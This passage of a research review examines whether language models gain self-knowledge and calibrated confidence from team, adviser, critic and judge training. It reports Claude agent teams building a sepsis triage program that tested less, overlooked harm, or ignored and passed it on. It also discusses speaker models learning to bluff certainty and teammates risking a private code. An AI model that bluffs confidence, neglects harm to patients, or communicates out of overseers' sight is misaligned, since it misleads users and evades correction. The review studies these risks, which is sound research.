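LACIE therefore changed how the model worded its answers when it answered alone, on new questions and to new listeners. But it is closer to direct supervision than its design suggests, because the listener converts the speaker's wording into a confidence rating and the answer key determines whether that rating was deserved. The results don't show whether the speaker learned anything new about its own accuracy. It may already have had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and learned to put it into words. One could test this by measuring, before and after training, how well the probability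 it gives its own answers separates right from wrong.

### Working in a team

In MASCAL, a method from Fan and colleagues, the listener is a teammate. One agent answers part of a question, or drafts an answer to all of it, and passes on its work with an estimated probability that the work is right. The next agent decides whether to rely on that work, revise it or search further. Both agents learn to estimate probabilities by direct supervision.

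The order of training shows that the first agent gets little of its self-knowledge from its teammate. Fan and colleagues train the first agent, freeze it, and only then train the second to use its reports. In the mathematics task, the first agent solves the whole problem by itself and the second reviews the solution. The first agent's confidence has an AUROC of 0.895. The second agent, which sees both the solution and that confidence, scores 0.893. On logic questions, the second agent does somewhat better than the first, with 0.787 against 0.750.

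They also trained teams that exchanged answers and evidence but not confidence, and rewarded them only for correct answers. On questions that required searching through several documents, this training raised accuracy from 41.5% to 47.5% when one agent handed work to another, but the AUROC of the final answer's confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.63. When two agents reported to a third, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 54.8% and the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.59. In mathematics, however, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.81. A team can therefore become more accurate while its members get worse at recognizing their mistakes. Collaborative self-play may have avoided this because a hedge could change the team's answer, and so its reward.

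Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, reward the messages themselves. In their training game, up to four copies of a model must choose the best of four options. Each option has a rating of −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the highest total wins. Each agent sees only part of the table. The method, CoSIR, measures how far the team is from the answer by its surprisal:

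team surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

A message's value is the amount by which it reduces this sum. If a rating raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, its value is two bits. Agents also earn rewards for requesting a rating that a teammate has and for choosing well with the information they have.

Some of these rewards come close to targeting self-knowledge. An agent earns nothing for sharing a rating it guessed correctly, because neither its briefing nor a teammate's report supported the claim, and it is penalized for inventing a rating. It therefore has to keep track of what it has evidence for. But that evidence is in the text in front of it, so it can find the gaps by reading, which is a different task from recognizing that it has forgotten a composer's birthplace.

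The training carried over to seven new collaborative tasks. Qwen3-8B improved by an average of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for training on team results alone. Agents shared more of their private information and ignored their teammates less often. Across the three models tested, the share of conversations in which agents went ahead without asking for a needed clarification fell from 36.4% to 32.0%.

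Chen and colleagues also tested the models alone on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Scores rose or fell by less than one percentage point, which shows that the training did little harm to the models' abilities. The tests did not measure self-knowledge, because they checked whether answers were right and not how confident the models were in them.

### Advising another model

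Pupils who taught Betty, the computer character, worked harder and often learned more of the subject. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small models in a similar role. The adviser writes advice for each problem, a larger model that is not being trained uses it, and the adviser earns a reward based on the result. In the tax version, the adviser receives the larger model's attempt to calculate what someone owes before writing its advice.

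GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of the tax problems right by itself, 52.0% with an untrained adviser, and 76.8% with a trained one. Without further training, the trained adviser also raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 problems.

These results don't show why the trained adviser was better. If the advised model has accuracy a, and advice corrects a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones, then

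change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ah

The untrained adviser must have spoiled at least 20% of GPT-4.1 mini's right answers to lower its accuracy as much as it did. The trained adviser must have corrected at least 34% of the wrong ones. The improvement from training could have come from learning the tax rules, or partly from learning when to leave a good answer alone, which requires some sense of when one's own advice is likely to be wrong. Reporting the rates of spoiled and corrected answers separately would help to distinguish these explanations. Asking the adviser to solve the problems itself and state its confidence would test its self-knowledge directly. Asawa and colleagues aimed to improve the advised model, so they measured that model's performance.

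*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) came closer to a useful test, perhaps unintentionally. Its adviser, called a reflector, reads a record of another agent's attempts at household chores or simple computer games and rewrites that agent's instructions. The reflector's reward is the agent's average score when retrying the same tasks. Trained reflectors did better than an untrained one on most kinds of task they had not seen.

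The reflector and the agent it advised both started as Qwen2.5-7B, so the reflector was learning to diagnose the failures of a copy of its earlier self. If practice at understanding others' mistakes can improve self-knowledge, it should do so when the two models are so similar. Testing this would require only one more step, in which the reflector predicts its own success at a new chore and then attempts it.

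### The critic and the judge

Of the three roles, the critic's seems closest to self-assessment, since both involve deciding whether an answer is good. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first asked models to criticize their own answers and revise their confidence. Without training, this made calibration worse on factual questions and only slightly better in mathematics.

GPT-4o then wrote the criticism, comparing a smaller model's reasoning with a reference solution and explaining whether the stated confidence was too high or too low. The smaller model learned to produce these critiques from 2,000 examples. On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, this training raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's confidence from 0.61 to 0.64 and lowered its calibration error from 0.23 to 0.18. Training on plain scores of 80% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones did almost as well (0.63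 and 0.19). On simple factual questions, neither method made much difference.

Zong and colleagues also report that a student can become better calibrated than its teacher. On altered mathematics problems, another 7-billion-parameter student model had a calibration error of 0.41 when it stated its uncertainty, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o. But the student got 68% of the problems right and GPT-4o only 42%. The student would have had a lower error, 0.32, if it had claimed complete certainty every time. Its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, so its lower calibration error than GPT-4o's is poor evidence that it had learned its limits.

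*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict how an outside judge will rate its work. After each reply to an open-ended request, Qwen3-4B predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that the judge, GPT-5.4, would give its reply for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When the model had a few examples in its prompt but no extra training, its agreement with the judge was between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect.

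Training on 160 examples raised agreement on the hardest benchmark from 0.50 to 0.61. An adaptation of RLCR, which used about 31 times as many examples, reached 0.54. The gains persisted with judges the model had not trained with. Zhang, Shan and colleagues conclude that the training was "elicitation rather than acquisition", meaning it brought out an ability the model mostly had already.

However, a model could also beat random guesses by predicting the judge's usual scores every time, and any reader can see whether a reply is long or complicated. The untrained model's agreement is therefore stronger evidence of familiarity with how judges score than of self-knowledge. Still, the result is a warning that an improvement after social training may reveal an ability the model already had, as with 3-year-olds who admit ignorance to a partner. Only a careful test before training can rule that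 out.

In both experiments, the training concerned the model's own answers. The most direct test of whether judging others teaches self-knowledge would be to train a model only on judging other agents, then measure its confidence in its own answers when it works alone. None of the experiments in this group did that.

The following table compares what each method trained with what the researchers later tested.

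| Training | What the training favored | Own confidence scored? | Confidence tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gul and colleagues | Right answers with few searches | No | Yes, through requests for help |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Belief in right answers, disbelief in wrong ones | Yes, through a listener | Yes, as listeners heard it |
| Fan and colleagues | Right answers and accurate probabilities | Yes | Yes, for the first agent |
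| Chen and colleagues | Useful messages, requests and choices | No | No |
| Asawa and colleagues | The advised model's success | No | No |
| Shalev and colleagues | The advised agent's success | No | No |
| Zong and colleagues | Critiques like the teacher's | Yes, in words | Yes |
| Zhang, Shan and colleagues | Good replies and predicting the judge | Yes, against the judge's scores | Yes |

Only MASH trained a model without scoring its confidence and also tested that confidence when the model worked alone, but the model's helper was a search engine. The methods with the most social interaction either supplied confidence labels or did not test confidence.

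### Persuasion, private signals and dependence

Interaction can also teach habits, such as persuasion, that look like self-knowledge when a model is talking to others but fail in other settings. After LACIE training, Mistral-7B gave more detailed answers and sometimes took a superior tone. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The answer was right, and the ranking of outcomes used in training had rewarded the model for convincing listeners of right answers.

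The answer key kept this in check. If the reward had depended only on acceptance, a wrong answer the listener believed would have ranked above one the listener doubted, and the best policy would have been to sound sure every time. Listeners would then have learned nothing from the model's tone. Children aged 5 and 6 would reward a speaker in this way, because they believe the witness who always sounds confident. An adviser rewarded for results has less reason to bluff, since persuading the other model of a mistake lowers the reward. But an adviser that is usually right may still do well by always sounding certain.

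A second risk is that a speaker trained with one listener could learn phrases that sway only that listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the same Mistral-7B listener for training and for their main tests, so their results with human listeners are better evidence that the speaker's hedges carried their ordinary meaning. Keeping the listener fixed also helps, because the two models cannot develop a private language together. CoSIR similarly uses fixed rules and an unchanging copy of Qwen3-8B to extract the ratings from each message, so an agent gains nothing from a code that only its trained teammates understand.

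Dependence on a partner is harder to prevent. Fan and colleagues hid the first agent's confidence from the second after both had finished training. In mathematics, the second agent judged solutions almost as accurately as before (77.4%, down from 78.7%), but it became much worse at estimating how likely its own answer was to be right, and its Brier score doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. On questions that required searching, accuracy also fell, from 59% to 50%, and the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.30.

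Some loss is reasonable because the second agent had less information. But a model that correctly accounted for the missing information would have become less confident and stayed calibrated. This experiment removed only a number, and the second agent still had its partner's answer and evidence. Removing the partner entirely would be a harder test.

Agreement can create the same kind of dependence. Suppose two agents are each 80% sure of the same answer. If their evidence is independent, the chance that they are right is

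0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If two agents are each 80% confident in the same answer, combining their confidence as if they were independent gives 94%. But if one merely adopted the other's answer, the chance that it is right is still 80%. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) found that assuming independence made the combined confidence too high, because agents that had read each other's reasoning were partly repeating the same evidence. Multiplying the combined log-odds by a number below 1 improved calibration without changing which answers ranked highest. Multiplying by 0.5, for example, turns the 94% back into 80%.

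Debate did not reliably help the agents judge their own answers either. Across 30 pairs of models, with confidence measured by the probability of the words in the answer, a round of debate improved selective prediction on two benchmarks and worsened it on three. These models had not trained together, but a model trained in a team of its own copies could easily learn to treat agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

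### When nobody checks

Pupils checked their arithmetic more after looking for ProJo's mistakes, but language models may be less careful when they work in teams. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude models built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the models had to choose. A model working alone was usually more careful than a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on that model.

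Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs the model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. So how a model behaved alone did not predict how it behaved in a team.

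Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether anyone tested the finished program on real data, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Teams tested and noticed the harm less often than lone agents, and when they did notice it, they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on. A lone agent's program caught 24 points more sepsis cases on average, but only 4 points more once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. This is a correlation within the runs, and the same behaviors explained the gap less well on the news task. The explanation is consistent with the agents' instructions, which made each programmer responsible for one part and no one responsible for the safety of the whole program.

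Tests of possible remedies support the same conclusion. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did giving them a group chat or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system. Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code, worked better. Results were most reliable when the manager also wrote a safety document before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, the safety lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, the document alone by 15, and the two together by 32. The lead helped largely by restoring testing and repair. The document seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it did not make them test more.

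These results come only from Claude models that were given instructions but no further training. The agents were also weighing safety against cost, rather than judging whether they knew an answer. But an agent finds its errors by checking, and a shared reward does not by itself determine who should check. A model trained in a team could learn that someone else will catch its errors, and then have nobody to catch them when it works alone. Having the models take turns being responsible for the final result during training would give each one practice at checking. Testing whether a model kept checking would require a prompt that doesn't assign it that role.

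## Is knowing which questions defeat other models the same as knowing oneself?

Suppose a model was trained only to judge other agents, and its confidence in its own answers became more accurate. It could still have learned nothing about itself, because much of what makes a question hard for one model makes it hard for others too.

Imagine two models, A and B, that answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right.

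| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 |
| A wrong | 10 | 30 |

If the two models' successes were unrelated, both would be right on about 36 of the 100 questions (0.6 × 0.6 × 100). They are both right on 50, so many of the same questions are hard for both.

Suppose A learns to predict perfectly which questions B gets right, and answers only those 60. It gets 50 of them right, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 83%. If A instead answered every question, with high confidence on those 60 and low confidence on the rest, its AUROC would be 0.79, almost the same as the 0.81 of the split version in the opening example. A looks self-aware by the usual measures, but everything it has learned is about B. It skips 10 questions it would have answered correctly and gets 10 others wrong, and knowing B even better would not help with either group.

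This may not matter to a user who mainly wants fewer wrong answers, but it matters a great deal when someone has to choose between the two models. At least one of them is right on 70 of the questions, so choosing perfectly would give 70 right answers. Shared difficulty can't guide that choice because it is the same for both models. Picking at random on the 20 questions where they differ gives 60 right answers on average, the same as using either model alone. Getting the other 10 depends on knowing where A and B differ.

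Anyone with A's old exam papers, including A, could learn from them that A is bad at chemistry. Privileged knowledge would give A a second way to know its weaknesses, through something the papers don't reveal, such as an internal signal, when it reads a new question, that it has failed to retrieve a name.

### When another model is the better judge

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own answers and each other's would be right. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. In one condition the predictor saw the answer it was judging, and in the other it saw only the question.

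| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy, answer shown | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 84.6% | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 84.4% | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen | Llama | 84.4% | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama | Llama | 80.7% | 77.6% | 0.747 |

When the answers were visible, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Qwen is the stronger model on this exam, so it could often identify a wrong answer because it could answer the question correctly itself. Hiding the answers removed that advantage, and the two models then predicted Llama's success about equally well.

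The accuracies with hidden answers are less informative than they look, because Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3%, so a predictor that always expected success would have done about as well as any of these. AUROC is a better measure. Qwen predicted both sets of answers slightly better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability matters more than whether a model is predicting its own answers. Still, the average AUROC is 0.755 when the models predict their own answers and 0.743 when they predict each other's. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives differences of 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small could be due to chance, and if they are real, they suggest that the models have little privileged knowledge of themselves.

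Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including its own. This predictor judged Qwen3-8B's answers better (AUROC 0.867) than one trained only on Qwen3-8B's record (0.835). Practice at judging others can therefore improve a model's assessment of its own answers, although this predictor saw the answers and learned from eight models' records instead of one. It also judged Phi-3-mini's answers better (0.876) than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.853), despite not having been trained on that record, so the improvement was not specific to Qwen3-8B.

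Xiao and colleagues' general predictor had also learned something about individual models. In a version that was given only the letter each model chose, removing the model's name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. But the predictor had learned this from the models' records, as any observer could. A separate predictor is therefore enough if the aim is only to filter out bad answers. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the general predictor let Llama3-70B answer 30% more questions than Llama's own, untrained confidence did.

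### Questions on which models disagree

Most exam questions can't be used to tell self-knowledge from knowledge of others. In the example, A and B have the same result on 80 of the 100 questions, so a perfect judge of B would also be right about A on those 80 and wrong about A only on the other 20.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with two probes. They trained the first on a model's internal activity, recorded before it answered a question, to predict whether the answer would be right. They trained the second to predict the same model's success from a different model's activity on the same question. If the model has privileged knowledge, the first probe should do better. They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

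On the full question sets, reading a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage over reading another model's. Gemma was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activity was also usually the best outside guide to the other two models, which suggests that its representations are better in general. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe reading another model's activity could do well without any information particular to the model it was judging.

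Ashuach and colleagues kept the same probes and looked only at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probe reading the model's own activity now did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They put the advantage at about 5%, which is a share of the possible improvement and not a difference in AUROC:

share = (own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC)

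In a later comparison that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034 in AUROC, or 6.8% by this formula. These figures imply that the outside probe scored about 0.50, which is chance, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. A signal that weak would do little to help a model decide when to abstain. However, the figures are averages over the network's layers, and at the most informative layer Gemma's advantage was 0.081.

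The test also puts the outside probe, which reads B's activity, at a disadvantage. Suppose B's activity contains a private signal of whether B will succeed. The probe learns to use that signal because it helps predict A's success on most questions, but on the questions where A and B disagree, it always predicts the wrong result for A. Part of the gap may therefore come from the signal misleading the probe that reads B, rather than from useful information in A's activity. The gap is still meaningful, because a signal particular to B would itself be privileged knowledge, but it probably exaggerates how much more A's activity reveals about A. Reading a third model's activity on the same questions would be a fairer comparison.

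There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on one set of grade-school problems the outside probes usually did better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect, whereas success on a factual question depends on what a particular model retained from training. Consistent with this explanation, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, where other research has located the recall of facts.

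Even on factual questions, much of the signal was familiarity with the topic. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance.

Two other papers suggest caution about what such tests detect. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, examined cases where a model rejected its own right answer or endorsed its own wrong one. Probes trained to detect right answers tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, so they were tracking the model's judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer was right. Ashuach and colleagues could face the same problem, although they read the model's activity before the answer began and Lu read it at the end. An advantage from reading a model's own activity might reflect how strongly the model favours an answer. Yax and colleagues found that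 this signal carries over to new subjects but misses confident errors.

Models can also disagree for reasons other than a difference in knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A model that favors the letter C will disagree with others on many questions because of that preference. The factual questions Ashuach and colleagues used had open answers, which avoids this problem. Researchers who use multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options.

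### Twenty models with much the same doubts

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, instead examined what models report. They asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to say yes or no to whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. For general-knowledge questions taken from SQuAD, they removed the passage containing the answer and asked whether the model could answer without it.

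The models mostly had low confidence on the same factual questions. A single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in their confidence on SQuAD, and they differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no. This scale was not very accurate. It correlated 0.59 with how hard the questions actually were for the models, but only 0.23 once Moran and Whiting excluded the questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

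They then compared the models two at a time. If Claude predicts it can answer a question and Gemini predicts it can't, Claude should be more likely to succeed where Gemini fails. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which would be 1 if differences in confidence always matched differences in performance and 0 if the two were unrelated. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On SQuAD, even this small relationship disappeared among models of similar overall accuracy. When a weak model often predicts failure and a strong one often predicts success, their differences in confidence will tend to match their differences in performance, even if neither can tell which questions it will get wrong.

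MATH was the exception. The relationship there held even among equally accurate models, but it came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason step by step. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often worked through it first and then reported how it had gone. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The distinction may not matter much to a user, because a model that tries a problem and honestly reports failure is still useful. But delegating saves no computation if the model must first solve every problem to decide whether to delegate it.

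Yes-or-no answers leave out much of the information about a model's confidence. If A has a 95% chance of being right and B a 55% chance, both may sensibly say yes, and the question then adds nothing to the comparison. If a model says yes to almost everything, there are very few differences to analyze. Moran and Whiting also asked each question only once in this part of the study, so a "yes" could mean anything from near certainty to a slight preference.

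The yes-or-no format probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Suppose A and B, from the example at the start, each say yes to 80% of the questions they get right and 40% of those they get wrong, but otherwise share no doubts. Each model's replies then have an AUROC of 0.70, and τ is about 0.26. That is seven times the figure for SQuAD, so yes-or-no replies can reveal a moderate amount of individual self-knowledge if models have it and divide their replies fairly evenly between yes and no.

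Moran and Whiting also asked one or two representative models per benchmark the same question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a finer measure of confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, this share predicted the model's success with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average of all the models' single replies reached 0.75. The group average did better than the model's own share in six of seven such comparisons and was almost level in the seventh. Part of this advantage comes from averaging, which removes noise, but a model with good private information should have been harder to beat.

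In half the benchmarks, a simple classifier that counted features such as hedging words in a model's reasoning also predicted success better than the model's own replies did. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the AUROC was 0.71 for the classifier and 0.63 for GPT-4o's replies. The classifier had learned from marked answers and the models had not, so the result applies to models without special training in reporting their confidence. It is an argument for training models to use the kind of features the classifier counted.

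### Predicting one's own behavior

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence that models have privileged access to themselves in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own output, such as the second letter of the next word they would write or whether the number they chose would be even. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. On new tasks, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other did. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behavior raised its score only to about 35%.

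Another experiment is harder to explain by memorized facts. Binder and colleagues changed a trained GPT-4o's behavior by training it further on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without teaching it how its behavior had changed. The model then predicted its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorized a description of itself would have kept predicting the old behavior. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a model's self-knowledge updates when its behavior changes.

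Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would write and then identifies the requested property of that output. But predicting an answer is different from knowing whether it is right. A model could correctly predict that it would name Sydney as the capital of Australia without knowing that this is wrong. The ability might still help indirectly. On one task, the trained Llama predicted how often it would give each possible output with an average error of 8.7 points, compared with 21.3 when GPT-4o predicted Llama's outputs. A model that predicts its answers would vary has a reason to doubt them, but it would still miss the errors it makes every time.

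The advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Models could learn to predict whether they would abandon an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). Models also failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about their own behavior, including whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. The models improved, but Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, and only one pair of models showed the advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on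 claims about themselves and about each other, and a model trained on the other's behavior predicted it as well as the other model did. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own past behavior and predicted what they would do in new situations. Their predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.19 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records reached 0.28.

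A recent result supports Binder and colleagues. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanation of its answer helps others predict its behavior in related cases. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger.

Researchers also dispute what a self-prediction advantage would mean. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that they predict themselves no better than this similarity effect would suggest. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues also set a stricter standard for privileged access, under which a model's report about itself should be more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same amount of computation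 or less. This test is demanding because an outsider with a copy of the model can run it.

The disagreement about introspection matters less for knowing one's limits than it might seem, because even if similarity explains the advantage, a model can still use its resemblance to itself. It is uncertain whether the advantage extends from predicting outputs to predicting errors. The most direct evidence that it does is the small gap Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions.

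### Are good judges of partners good judges of themselves?

Leading models can make very good decisions about when to rely on others. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with imperfect partners. In each scenario, the model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check the result, help the partner or do the work itself. They specified each partner's chance of success and the cost of each action, so they could calculate the best decision at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. Qwen3.8 27B scored lowest, at 56.5%.

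The weaker models responded to evidence about their partners, but often in the wrong way. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a test of a junior colleague that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought tests in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worthwhile. It also missed cheaper ways to learn about partners. In 15 scenarios, the best opening move cost a little more at first but revealed which partner was reliable, and Sonnet 5 chose a move that cost less immediately in 14 of them.

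These errors came partly from poor planning. In 24 of the scenarios, the researchers also tested the models with the exact probability of each partner's condition. This corrected some bad decisions but spoiled some good ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could judge a partner without being given the rules. It also doesn't measure self-knowledge, since a model could make every choice correctly without estimating its own chance of getting anything right. Sol might be excellent at judging both its partner and itself, or it might have succeeded by calculating expected costs well. Baer and colleagues found no link between judging others and judging oneself in children, but nobody seems to have given one set of language models comparable tests of both.

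*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this, by having 12 models score their own and one another's answers. On TruthfulQA, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.90 with their average scores from peers, but at only 0.54 with the scores they gave themselves. Each peer score averages the opinions of 11 judges and each self-score comes from one, so the peer scores have much less noise, and the gap does not show that models know others better than themselves. With only 12 models, the 95% interval around 0.54 is also wide, from about −0.05 to 0.85. The figures compare only the models' overall scores, so they do not show whether the models that judged their peers well also judged themselves well, or whether any model knew which of its own answers were wrong.

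A proper test would have each model predict, question by question, whether it and a partner will answer correctly. It would then check whether the models that are good at telling their own successes from their failures are also good at doing so for a partner. The test would have to control for accuracy, since a model that knows the right answer can use it to grade any other model's answer. Finding enough models would be a problem, because detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power takes about 85 independent models, and models from the same family aren't independent. It would be easier to train one model to judge partners and measure how its self-assessment changes.

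### When the partner is a copy

In collaborative self-play, the partner runs on the same weights, so its weaknesses are also the model's own. If B in the opening example were an exact copy of A that always gave the same answers, both would be right on the same questions, and A would learn when it is right by learning when B is right. If A then answered only those questions, its accuracy would be 100%, not 83%, and it would not decline any question it could have answered correctly.

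This makes a copy better than an unrelated model for practicing judgment, provided that someone else supplies the right answers. But a copy can't correct errors it shares with the original, and even unrelated models share many of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Related models share even more errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two Llama models, one based on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

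Slight differences between copies don't help much. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tested whether disagreement between copies of a small model, with weights stored at different numerical precisions, revealed errors that the model's own confidence had missed. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, adding the disagreement to its confidence made no measurable difference on three of four tests and raised the AUROC by 0.018 on the fourth. A smaller model improved a little on two tests.

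A shared team reward teaches a helper only where it differs from its partner, and copies of the same model differ almost only in their tools. A helper would learn more with a different model as its partner. Suppose A is right on 40% of history questions and B on 80%, and the asker prefers a plain answer to a hedged one 80% of the time, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. If both answer plainly, each is chosen half the time. If A hedges instead, the team's expected accuracy rises by (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. If B were a copy of A with the same tool, hedging would not raise accuracy, and the reward would not teach A that it is weak in history.

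What A learns would still depend on B, since A would learn to answer history questions plainly if B were right on only 20% of them. Training A with several partners of different strengths would make it harder for A to succeed by learning one partner's weaknesses.

Whichever partner a model trains with, its solo test should include questions that it gets right and another model gets wrong, and the reverse. Suppose A has trained by judging B. If A has learned only which questions B gets wrong, its confidence will predict its own success no better than chance on the questions where they differ, and probably worse. If it does better than chance, researchers can train a third model on A's record to predict A's success on the same questions. A's confidence would have to beat those predictions to count as evidence of privileged knowledge.
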